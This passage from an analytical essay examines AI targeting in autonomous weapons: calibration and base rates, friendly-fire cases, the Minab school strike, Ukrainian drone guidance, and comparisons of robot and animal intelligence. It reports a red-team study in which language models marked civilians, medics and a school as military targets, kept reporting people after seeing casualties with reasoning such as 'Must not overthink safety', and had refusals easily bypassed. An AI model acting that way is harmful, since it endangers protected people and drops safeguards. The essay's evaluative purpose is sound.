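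Even a sound result of this kind would cover only volunteers performing movements from a fixed list. A man with a broken arm who is trying to surrender under fire may make none of those movements. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested current general-purpose models on mostly computer-generated drone scenes, and the models often marked surrendering soldiers as targets. Nardacci (2026) argues in *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* that where surrender recognition is technically achievable, systematically leaving it out of military AI may warrant legal scrutiny. Such a safeguard would be worth having for plain cases, such as soldiers who have dropped their weapons and raised their hands, but it would not show whether they were sincere.

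### Scores and thresholds

The software finally produces a score, such as 0.9 for "fighter". This means a 90% chance that the man is a fighter only if the system is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that when a calibrated system gives a score of 0.8, it is right about 80% of the time. Engineers can check this on test data and adjust the scores until they match the system's accuracy, but under distribution shift they often stop matching. The system may then give high scores to wrong answers, low scores to right ones, or a mixture of both that varies with the object's type and size.

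Recalibrating the scores normally requires examples from the new conditions with known answers, which an army entering a new town is unlikely to have. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares two earlier studies of detectors and concludes that recalibration can make confidence scores more reliable even when accuracy still falls. In one of the studies, on foggy street scenes, the scores improved but the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear air. More reliable scores would still be a real gain for a weapon, because a correctly low score can stop a shot, but they would not protect a bystander the detector missed entirely.

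A threshold set in one place can also produce more false alarms than intended in another. Venkat and Anjali used photographs from one mountain location to set thresholds that would produce a chosen number of false alarms per frame, then applied the same thresholds at other locations. The standard detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended. Their own smaller detector, made for a cheap onboard computer, produced 3.6 to 4.5 times as many.

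Someone has to choose the threshold. Raising it spares more civilians but lets more fighters go, and no measurement can determine the right trade-off between the two. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) object that military AI turns complex, context-dependent assessments into numerical thresholds and so narrows commanders' judgement. They were writing about software that proposes targets to officers, but the objection applies more strongly to an autonomous weapon, because no officer reviews the case after the software computes the number.

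### How the base rate changes the result

Even a calibrated system with known error rates can be right nearly every time in one place and wrong most of the time in another. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of people in view who are lawful targets. Suppose a system flags 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 2% of civilians, and it is used in two places with a thousand people each.

| | Town | Front line |
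|---|---|---|
| Fighters in view | 10 | 950 |
| Civilians in view | 990 | 50 |
| Fighters flagged (95%) | 9.5 | 902.5 |
| Civilians flagged (2%) | 19.8 | 1 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 32% | 99.9% |

In the town, about two out of three people the system flags are civilians. Its error rates are the same as at the front, but there are 99 civilians for every fighter, so 2% of the civilians is a larger number than 95% of the fighters. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of fighters the system flags and *f* its false-positive rate (the share of civilians it wrongly flags), then the share *P* of flagged people who are fighters is

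*P* = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Finding more of the fighters hardly helps. If the system flagged all ten, *P* would only rise from 32% to 34%. The false-positive rate has to come down. Solving the formula for it gives

*f* = *sb*(1 − *P*) / (*P*(1 − *b*)).

If the system detects 95% of fighters (*s* = 0.95) and fighters make up 1% of the people it scans (*b* = 0.01), then for 95% of the people it flags to be fighters (*P* = 0.95), its false positive rate *f* can be no higher than about 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 civilians. A system with a 2% false positive rate would have to cut it to a fortieth to reach that level, and one in twenty of the people it flagged would still be a civilian.

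Raising the threshold reduces false positives but also misses more fighters. If the scores of fighters and of civilians each follow a bell curve of the same width, a threshold high enough to make 95% of the flags correct would catch only about six of the ten fighters. Adding a second check would work better if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two such checks, each with the original error rates, would both flag about nine fighters and 0.4 civilians, so 96% of the people flagged twice would be fighters. But a second look at the same man with the same rifle is likely to repeat the mistake. Venkat and Anjali sent a detector's 16 best candidates to a larger model on the ground. This raised the share of people found from 44.9% to 53.7%, but they could not establish that it reduced false detections.

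These numbers support a reply to critics who call autonomous weapons unreliable. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a weapon is reliable only for a particular task, in a particular place, with a particular user. A rifle that works well in a forest may jam in a sandy desert, and a trained marine will keep it working there longer than a novice would. This argument is correct but incomplete. It implies that a commander who keeps the imaginary system at the front line could trust most of its flags. It also implies that a commander can learn very little from a manufacturer's claim of "98% accuracy" without the base rate, which he probably doesn't know in a town and which changes when families come home.

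### Firing, deception and repeated errors

Once the score passes the threshold, the software sends a command to the weapon. Time passes between the last image and the impact, and in that time a man holding a rifle may put it down, or a child may come round the corner of a farmhouse. Soldiers' bullets and shells have the same problem, which gets worse the longer the weapon takes to reach its target.

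Unlike weather, an enemy interferes with cameras on purpose. Armies have long used camouflage and decoys, and they can now also exploit patterns in how the software responds that its developers may not know about. An enemy who finds such a pattern could hide his fighters, or make civilians or the attacker's own troops register as targets. A high score doesn't rule out a false target, because the deception is designed to produce high scores for the wrong things. Tests on ordinary photographs don't measure this risk, since nobody in the photographs was trying to fool the detector.

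Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, lists enemy manipulation, hacking, software errors and unexpected surroundings as ways for a weapon to fail. He was mainly worried about the scale of a failure. If one soldier mistakes a shovel for a rifle, the soldier next to him may not, but weapons of the same type that run the same software share the same flaw and may all fail together under conditions that trigger it. With no person approving each attack, one weapon could go on hitting the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

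Average error rates hide this danger. Suppose 100 soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of shooting the wrong person on a given day, and 100 robots share a flaw that has a 1% chance of making them all do so that day. Both groups shoot an average of one wrong person a day, but the soldiers will almost never shoot more than a handful in a day, while the robots will shoot none on most days and 100 on a day when the flaw appears. Buying from several suppliers would help only if their products failed in different conditions, and the three detectors that Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested all failed in the same dim light. One advantage of shared software is that once engineers have corrected a flaw, they can correct it in every copy, which nobody can do with soldiers.

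### Which limits are shrinking

Robots are getting better at perceiving people. Farooq, Brenner and Stütz (2026), in *FlyPose*, trained a system on several collections of aerial images and improved the detection of people by an average of 6.8 points on a standard 100-point measure. On a difficult test of body posture, the gain was 16.3 points. The system takes about 20 milliseconds per image and has run on board a drone in flight, so a drone no longer needs a large computer on the ground to estimate how someone is standing.

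Other sensors can overcome some of the worst conditions. Venkat and Anjali describe an earlier drone that combined heat images taken along its path to suppress the foliage blocking its view. It found 38 of 42 people hidden in forest, with one false alert on planned routes, though it flew at a height of only about 35 metres and a speed of about a metre a second. Training on darkened photographs has helped less. Vinaykumar and Kamasani raised the share of people found at their darkest level from zero to between 6% and 19%, but on the real night images the retrained detector found only 4 people, up from 2.

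Calibration is improving too. According to research reviewed in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, larger models with more training data tend to be more accurate and better calibrated on unfamiliar images. The method in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) cut one measure of calibration error by 40% on a set of medical images, without using any data from the conditions it was tested under. Researchers have also begun to work on context. *Drone-PUR* (2026) tests whether models can connect visual clues in a drone image by logical inference, which is roughly what a person does when noticing that the man with the long object is standing next to a half-built fence.

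This kind of inference needs a clue, and if nothing in the picture distinguishes a shepherd from a fighter, a sharper picture won't help. The missing facts have to come from elsewhere, such as days of observation or people who know the village. A human sentry often lacks them too. Engineers can't solve the problem of deception permanently, because the enemy adapts to each improvement. Progress on putting the rules of war into software has also been slow. Cools and Maathuis report that most attempts had failed and that no practical method existed for the qualitative side of proportionality, although the studies they reviewed end in 2023 and don't cover the newer language models.

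Engineers could perhaps cut false positives to one fortieth, as the town would require, when the targets are tanks and artillery, because they can count the errors and work on them. They can't yet count errors properly when the targets are fighters among civilians. To measure a rate of 1 in 2,000, they would need images from the kind of place where the weapon would operate, showing many thousands of people whose true status had been established by other means.

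## What tests and battlefields show about machine targeting

No army seems to have published a measurement of that kind. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* contrasts these weapons with driverless taxis. Waymo spent years collecting data from millions of miles of driving, then trained its software on that data and tested it under human supervision, and its cars still work only in carefully mapped places. Nobody has done the same for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, so that "the battlefield has become a testing ground".

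Published tests often don't cover whether a target is lawful. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available detectors on new military images taken from the air and the ground. It used only two categories, "person" and "vehicle", and counted both buses and tanks as vehicles, so a detector could get a perfect score without being able to tell them apart. These broad categories were sensible for the study's purpose, which was to see how well software trained on civilian pictures would work on military ones.

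### Three older cases

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, which Patriot's computer classified as an anti-radiation missile. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles covered many types from around the world and should have been much narrower, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The second aircraft was a US Navy Hornet, which the Patriot system misidentified as a ballistic missile.

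The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. It counted 41,000 coalition sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile. The board judged all nine interceptions to be successes or probable successes. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is a low rate, but telling friend from enemy was easier than it would be in a town, because missiles and aircraft fly differently and friendly aircraft carry identifying transponders.

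The US Air Force had a worse result with an experimental target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson described the test in December 2021, in remarks reported by the military news site Defense One. The program had been trained to find a single missile in images taken at an oblique angle. When it was given images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, but it estimated its accuracy at 90%. Simpson blamed the training data. Distribution shift would be expected to cause this kind of failure, though the only public account of the test is Simpson's short description.

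A March 2021 report by the United Nations panel of experts on Libya is the source of the common claim that the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives, was the first robot to hunt people by itself. The panel wrote that in 2020 drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating fighters, and that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had chosen a particular person on its own, or that one had killed anybody. According to New Space Economy, the drone has both a manual and an autonomous mode, and its manufacturer and Turkish officials denied that anyone had used it as a fully autonomous weapon. The report is reasonable evidence that the drone was in Libya, but it is weak evidence about who selected the targets and has no data on how often the targeting was correct.

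### The Vals AI study

The most detailed public test of how AI models respond to requests for targets came out on 17 November 2026. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI models, tested 14 general-purpose models, the kind people use for writing and programming, from eight developers. They asked the models for information that a weapon or its operator would need to decide on a strike, rather than for the decision itself, which such models usually refuse to make.

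For the first setting, they built a three-dimensional computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles and soldiers, as well as civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They placed almost 200 camera views in it to imitate drones that observe, drop bombs or crash into their targets. According to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов*, an article on a Russian security news site, they then used a neural network to add terrain details, video interference and parts of a drone's display, so that the pictures looked like real recordings. Each model received an image and an instruction to mark all visible military targets.

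The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, sometimes marked several of these in one image. The instruction was to mark only military targets, so a model that followed it correctly would not have marked an ambulance, even if it did not refuse to help kill soldiers.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in only 6% of trials in this setting. Vals AI counted any target, including correct ones, so this figure is not an error rate. A model that usually marks nothing won't often mark a civilian, but it also won't be much use for targeting. To assess the competence argument, one would want to know how many marks were wrong among the models that did mark targets, and how many real targets those models missed.

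The researchers also used real footage in which a drone approaches a soldier before what appears to be a strike. Claude Opus 5.5 kept marking the man up to the last frames, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at first refused the task. Following one man through a few seconds of video is much easier than deciding whether he is a lawful target, so this part of the study is better evidence of the models' willingness than of their judgement.

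#### Surveys in which the models saw the results

In the second setting, each model took part in a long survey by a simulated observation drone. The model had to report whether people were visible below, and in one version it also chose where the drone should go next. Each time it reported people, a simulated strike followed. The model then received a new image of the same place, showing the destruction and the dead and wounded people.

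Most models continued after seeing casualties. In one survey, GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations and received images of the aftermath following 20 of its reports. Some models described what was in the images in their written reasoning. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that one seemed to contain casualties and added "that's fine, just report". Kimi K3.1 Pro noted people lying on the ground, wrote "Must not overthink safety", and reported them as people below.

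Claude Opus 5.5 did better here than in the first setting, but not by enough to protect many people. According to Antipov, it refused to continue in about 90% of runs in one version of the survey. But in one run it stopped only after eight of its reports had led to strikes. The victims included civilians, children, people wearing press or aid-agency vests, and a surrendering soldier.

These models saw the people and did exactly what the instruction asked, but most showed no tendency to reconsider the instruction when the results came in. The laws of war require human attackers to reconsider, and to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. One would hope that a soldier who reported a child at a window, and then watched a shell hit the window, would speak up before reporting again. Still, the survey may exaggerate the problem, because the pictures were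 artificial and a model that recognised this might have treated the exercise as harmless.

#### Satellite images of a school

The third setting used real satellite images of Minab, a town in southern Iran where a primary school stands next to a military complex. An American strike hit the school on 28 February 2026. The images dated from 2024 and 2025, when a fence had already separated the school from the complex for several years. The more detailed ones showed children on a playground. The models had to mark military targets and rank them by priority.

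Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, or 69%. An older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, marked it in 6%. Three OpenAI models never marked it in their ordinary trials, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). Vals AI found it could easily overcome refusals throughout the study. When it applied the same method here, the three OpenAI models marked the school in 28%, 34% and 41% of trials. So their initial results probably didn't mean that they had recognised a school and would reliably spare it.

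The newer Anthropic model did much worse than the older one, which is striking because people tend to assume that a stronger model will also be a safer judge. The exact percentages are imprecise, however, because 32 trials is a small sample. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere between about 51% and 82%, and a model that marked the school one time in eleven would still have about a 5% chance of never marking it in 32 trials. All the trials also concerned one school right beside a legitimate target, an unusually difficult case, so they don't show how often a model would mark schools in general. Some models' training data may also have included accounts of the strike, which could have pushed their answers in either direction.

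#### What follows from the study

Vals AI acknowledges that most of its drone scenes were generated images. It also did not measure how accurately the models would find targets in a deployed weapon, whether their answers complied with the laws of war, or how they would perform in the American military's actual procedures. Large general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are also too slow for live targeting and need more computing power than a drone can carry.

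The researchers worry more about an indirect use, in which somebody has these models label large amounts of battlefield footage and then trains a small, fast program on the labels. If the large model labels medics as targets, the small program will learn to do the same, and its developers may never look at most of the footage.

I think the fairest reading — for the competence argument — is a modest one.

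The study shows that several of the best models available in late 2026 will mark protected people when instructed to mark military targets, though it doesn't give an error rate for any weapon. This fits what Anthropic's chief executive said in February about such systems being unreliable, and his company's model produced some of the clearest examples. Anthropic told TechCrunch that the tested uses broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards. OpenAI said it was working on changes to its models that would cover drones.

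### The strike on the school in Minab

The real attack came on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, when two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, while other counts go up to 175. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. Public information about the causes comes from satellite images and from officials who talked to reporters, mainly to Bloomberg in September.

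The images show that the building's use had changed long before the war. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that two watchtowers less than 50 metres from the school were gone by the end of 2016, and that the courtyard had a marked football pitch by August 2017. The Americans had classified the site as military years earlier. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), which carries a summary of the September reporting by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, American intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

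The software at issue, the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines intelligence and helps officers plan strikes. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces used it to hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, an average of one every minute and a half. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't do so for the school. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. Erfan (2026) also lists staffing cuts among the causes, along with overreliance on AI, in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's investigation.

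The headline "Pentagon blames AI" therefore overstates the case. According to the officials, an old database entry put the school at risk, and people relied on Maven for a check that its maker says it was not meant to perform. None of these accounts shows that an AI analyzed the school and classified it as a barracks. The Tomahawk was also not the kind of autonomous weapon under dispute, because people had approved the location it was sent to.

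Minab is still relevant to the case against autonomous weapons because the mistake was in verifying the target, and an autonomous weapon would have to do the last part of that work alone. A weapon that relied on the same outdated information would have hit the school too. One with a good camera might have noticed the football pitch and turned away, which would be a real advantage over a missile that flies to fixed coordinates. But Claude Opus 5.5 had pictures of the school and marked it anyway in most of its trials, so a designer would have to show that the check worked before anyone relied on it.

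A single disaster like the Minab strike can't show whether such software makes civilian deaths more or less common overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars, looked for a broader pattern in Somalia, where American forces used an early version of Maven's AI. It found that civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI targeting has already proved humane. It doesn't prove that the AI caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which could have raised deaths with or without the software.

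### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced the best evidence in favour of automation, though for a narrower task than choosing targets. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching its video. Enemy jamming can break the radio link, which also tends to fail just before impact, as the drone descends behind trees or buildings. With automated terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres even if the link fails. Other software helps drones navigate without satellite signals or points out possible targets to the pilot.

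The most widely quoted figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. She estimated that automating this kind of navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. She also wrote that units need one or two drones for each target instead of eight or nine. The two claims are roughly consistent, since hitting a target takes about seven drones on average at a 15% success rate and between one and two at 75%.

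These are broad estimates that don't come from a controlled trial. Units that get the better drones may also have better pilots or face less jamming. But such differences probably don't explain all of an improvement this large, which also has a good mechanical explanation. The software only has to track a particular vehicle that a person has just pointed out.

In these figures, however, a success means that the drone hit what the pilot had marked, even if he had marked an ambulance by mistake. So a 100% success rate would not show whether the software can choose a lawful target.

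Some reports describe drones that do more. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) says that the Lancet, a Russian drone widely used in Ukraine, "reportedly" finds its own targets and crashes into them. It is unclear how often Russian crews rely on this ability. In August 2026, Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed a Ukrainian test that it took as a sign that a model short of full autonomy may already be emerging, if only in "limited and contested form." In this model, software does more of the sensing and coordination, while people keep the final decision to use force. No hit rates or figures for mistaken targets from that test seem to be public.

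Vehicles would be a natural first set of targets for drones to choose among, because tanks are easy to recognise. Stronger models also seem to be getting better at telling some objects apart. In a simulated perimeter defence in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a cheap language model sent defenders after civilian camera drones, while a more capable one recognised them and advised leaving them alone. But the published excerpts of the models' reasoning are examples and don't establish how often either model was right.

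Soldiers may not keep using vehicles that are easy to classify. In 2023, a Ukrainian drone pilot with the callsign Lexus predicted that Russian soldiers would switch to civilian vehicles to avoid drones, putting civilians in danger, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*. If he was right, a program that learned to attack military trucks would find fewer of them, and its operators would be tempted to add vans and cars as targets. Choosing among vehicles would then become almost as hard as choosing among people, because the choice would depend on who was inside.

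There is thus good public evidence for machines that finish an attack on a vehicle a person has marked, but very little for machines that choose among people. Hit rates alone won't supply that evidence, because someone also has to find out afterwards who was killed. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that without such checks nobody can say whether AI tools are making things better or worse. The American military has been losing the people who do this work. In a letter to Hegseth published by Rep. Crow's office (2026) in October, members of Congress wrote that Central Command's civilian-harm staff had reportedly fallen from more than ten to one full-time employee, and that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians had gone from over thirty people to seven.

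## How robots compare with insects, apes and other animals

In 2011, Winfield compared the smartness of robots and insects on I'm a Scientist, without explaining how he measured it. He was writing about robots in general, so tests of targeting software can't show whether he was right. An ant finds food, learns its way around and helps to run a nest, and no robot of that time could do all of this. But Boss, a driverless car he admired, could drive in a way that an ant couldn't. Whether his claim was true depends on what counts as smart, which Winfield tried to work out a few years later.

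### Four kinds of intelligence

Winfield (2017), in *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?*, divided intelligence into four kinds, rejecting the idea that it is one thing that animals and robots have more or less of.

Morphological intelligence comes from the way a body is built. One example is a robot gripper made from a balloon full of coffee grounds. The balloon moulds around an object, a pump removes the air, and the grounds lock together and hold the object, with hardly any computing. Swarm intelligence belongs to a group, such as a colony of ants that builds a complicated nest with no ant in charge. Individual intelligence is the ability to respond to events by instinct and, in some animals and robots, to learn by trial and error. Social intelligence is the ability to learn from others, by imitation or instruction.

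Winfield drew the four kinds as the arms of a star, marked a level on each arm for various animals and robots, and joined up the marks. Four of his examples look like this in words:

| | Morphological | Swarm | Individual | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | More than a crocodile | Considerable | Some, including simple learning | None known |
| Crocodile | Some | None known | About half a human's | A little |
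| Human | Arguably less than an ant | A little, in crowds | Huge | Huge |
| Driverless car | A little, from tyres and suspension | None | Considerable for a robot | None |

The levels are his "crude guesses". His drawing implied that a crocodile has half the individual intelligence of a human. He doubted this, and suggested that a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the amount, might work better. He drew the robots separately, and wrote that a fair comparison would need a magnified view of the centre of the animals' star.

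None of his robots scored on more than two arms, while every animal scored on at least three. Typically a robot had a little morphological intelligence and a narrow form of one other kind. Winfield thought this helped to explain why robots fell so far short. He blamed the youth of the field and laboratories that each study one kind of intelligence and seldom try to combine several. The ant scored on three arms, so if his drawing is right, his earlier remark about insects overrated robots.

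Counting arms is a weak measure, though, because the count depends on how one divides intelligence. If Winfield had added an arm for arithmetic, robots would have gained a score that ants lacked. Some machines are also hard to place on the arms he chose. When one driverless car reveals a fault, the company can send a correction to every car in the fleet. This way of learning from others, which no crocodile has, isn't imitation or instruction as Winfield defined them.

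He looked for something researchers could count, and proposed the number of actions an animal or robot can choose between at a given moment. He saw the main difficulty himself: "turn the left motor" and "navigate safely to the charging station" could each count as one action. Another problem is that adding a gun to a robot gives it an extra action to choose from without making it more intelligent.

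### Dennett's ladder

To describe learning, Winfield used the philosopher Daniel Dennett's image of a tower with four floors, which sorts creatures by how they find out what to do. On the lowest floor are Darwinian creatures, which have only the responses they were born with, so their kind adapts through natural selection and not within a lifetime. Skinnerian creatures try different actions and repeat the ones that succeed. Popperian creatures can also model an action internally and reject a bad one before they try it. Gregorian creatures use tools that others have made, including language and mathematics, so they don't have to discover everything for themselves.

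An armed robot on the second floor, able to learn only by trial and error, would have to shoot the wrong people before learning that it shouldn't, unless its engineers confined the trials to a simulation. One on the third floor could foresee the effects of a shot and hold its fire, as the rule of proportionality sometimes requires of human attackers.

Each floor of the tower holds some of the creatures from the floor below, so a creature that uses language can also learn by trial and error and has working instincts. This describes animals reasonably well, since they evolved these abilities roughly from the bottom floor up. But engineers can build the abilities into a robot in any order.

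### Giving machines the animals' tests

Researchers can compare the intelligence of machines and animals directly when both can attempt the same task. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a simulated arena for such comparisons, in which a program steers a small character towards coloured balls that stand for food. Its 900 test tasks imitate experiments from animal psychology and fall into ten levels. In one task, the character sees a ball, the lights go out, and the ball rolls behind a wall, so the program has to keep track of something it can't see. In another, pushing one block would free the food, while pushing the other would knock it into a zone that ends the trial.

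More than 60 teams entered programs in a 2019 competition on these tasks, without having seen the tests. Researchers later gave some of the tasks to 59 children aged six to ten. The two best programs beat the children at fetching food in an open arena and roughly matched them at choosing between rewards, but the children did better overall. Tasks about hidden objects, quantities and cause and effect were difficult for both the programs and the children. One standard learning program would have finished 61st out of 64, one place below a program that moved at random, even though it had practised on a version of every task.

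*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models on 40 of the tasks. The models managed some of the easiest ones but scored close to zero on most of the later levels, and the children did better on every level. Some of the gap came from the controls, because the models had to write short movement scripts and saw one picture after each script, while the children could steer continuously. The models are also more than two years old. The tasks come from work with animals, but the comparison was with children, so neither study shows whether a program would beat a crow or a rat.

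*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 13 newer language models with rodents on text versions of nine classic laboratory experiments. The models were not told the goal. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 86.7% of trials, against a reference value of 78.9% for rodents and 38.0% for random moves. In an eight-arm maze that requires remembering which arms have already been visited, the model succeeded every time, against a reference value of 70% for rodents.

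These results don't show that the model is smarter than a mouse. Bugaud estimated the rodent values from published learning curves instead of testing mice. He also showed each model three kinds of text map and counted its best result for each experiment, which tends to raise scores. More importantly, the text removes most of what a mouse has to do. In the water maze, a mouse swims around looking for a platform it can't see, but the text map marked the platform with a symbol, so a simple program that headed for the symbol would succeed every time. The results are good evidence that language models can work out an unexplained goal from rewards, but the experiments didn't test whether the models could control a body.

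Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, proposed an embodied Turing test. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's, while an artificial animal passes the embodied test if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living animal. The task depends on the species, so an artificial beaver would have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. The researchers suggested starting with worms and flies and working up through fish and rodents to primates. No AI system was close to passing in 2022, and they wrote that none could build a nest, forage for berries or care for young.

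*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) proposes raising machines in the same visual surroundings as newly hatched chicks, to see whether they learn to recognise the same objects. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) would also require the machine's internal activity to resemble recordings from a brain. This requirement makes sense for scientists who want to understand brains, but it isn't needed to judge a robot's abilities, since a drone could recognise a tank well in a way that no animal does.

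None of this work compares a current robot with a chimpanzee, so Winfield's belief that robots were far behind apes still hasn't been tested directly. The closest substitute is to look at what robots can do in the physical world.

### What mobile robots can do in late 2026

The most capable new systems put a general-purpose AI model in charge of a robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes three layers in such a system. The top layer is a large model that works out what the user wants, makes a plan and checks the result. The middle layer supplies skills, such as grasping a cup, and the bottom layer keeps the robot balanced and moves its joints many times a second. Because the large model is slow, a separate monitor can stop the robot immediately if, for example, a person steps in its way.

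The most informative results on real hardware come from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). The researchers connected OpenAI's model to eight robots, from single arms to a humanoid, without training it for any of them. People supplied practical information, such as the limits of the joints and the position of the cameras. Some of the results were:

| Task | Successful trials |
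|---|---|
| Picking up rigid objects and placing them | 17 of 18 |
| Making a humanoid turn, approach and stop | 3 of 3 |
| Folding cloth with one arm | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching on wheels | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

One model controlling eight different robot bodies is a major advance on the robots Winfield knew. In one trial, a two-armed robot had to put a flower into a vase, but the hand holding the flower blocked its own camera's view of the opening. Without having been shown how, the model moved the other arm until that arm's camera had a view of the opening, then inserted the flower.

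The model was also slow. The researchers normally allowed an hour for each trial on a real robot. In a simulated series of tasks where the model succeeded more than 97% of the time, an attempt took nearly an hour of computing and cost about a dollar. The researchers found that the model's observations could be out of date by the time it acted. They could let it retry many times in simulation, but a real robot can break something or hurt somebody on the first attempt.

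Another set of tests shows that a model's knowledge can far exceed its abilities. *WorldLeague* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) tested 13 AI systems on 60 household tasks with simulated robots, such as fitting a cutting board into a narrow slot. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, completed 13 tasks, including one whose goal was already met at the start. No system made any progress on 27 of the 59 tasks that all of them attempted.

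After each attempt, Zhou and colleagues asked the language-based models questions about the scene and what had happened. In 347 attempts a model answered every question correctly, but in 72% of those it had made no measurable progress towards the goal, compared with 76% of all attempts. Models that understood the scene well enough to answer the questions were therefore only slightly more likely to have made progress.

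Walking robots have improved too. In *X-Nav Technical Report* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot followed an instruction in ordinary language to walk about 100 metres from an office lobby to a shop in the next building, without a map of the site. It went through a door, avoided obstacles, some of them moving, and followed a change of destination. The robot relied on a powerful computer elsewhere to send it directions over a network. An ant can find its way over rough ground without such help, but it can't follow instructions in human language.

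The report describes completed walks on one route and gives no success rate for it. Huang and colleagues explain why benchmark scores can mislead. On one standard navigation test, success rates rose from 37% to over 70% within two years. But that test uses routes of 10 to 15 metres inside a building where nothing else moves, and it counts stopping within three metres of the goal as success. Scores are lower in more realistic conditions. *LIVIN* (2026) tested a simulated humanoid on 45 routes through digital copies of lived-in homes, and the best system, again GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 41% of the time.

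Companies report higher figures for some skills. Generalist announced a model with 99% reliability, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). Ngo's *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (2026) reports that in January a humanoid robot from Figure unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 separate actions without human help. These results are impressive, but companies choose which skills to measure and which demonstrations to release.

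Figure's later test is more useful for judging how robots cope with new places. Its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had not seen before, and completed the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour did so in 9%. The right data therefore make a large difference, but even the better version is not yet reliable at housework.

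### Winfield's forecast

AI software has advanced much faster in subjects that need no body than in physical tasks. By late 2026 it had solved research problems in mathematics that people had worked on for decades, while the same kind of model, connected to a robot arm, failed to insert a plug in 11 attempts. Zador and colleagues quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who attributed this gap to evolution. He called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and said it rests on much older skills of sensing and moving that people use without noticing.

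Common sense seems to lie somewhere in between. *CogGym* (2026) compared 50 language models with people on 258 experiments about everyday reasoning. Newer and larger models came closer to people's answers, but they improved considerably more slowly than on mathematics and coding tests. In the video experiments, the best model accounted for 43% of the variation in people's answers, while one half of the human participants accounted for 92% of the variation in the other half. These scores measure resemblance to people, not correctness, so a model could score lower by avoiding a common human mistake.

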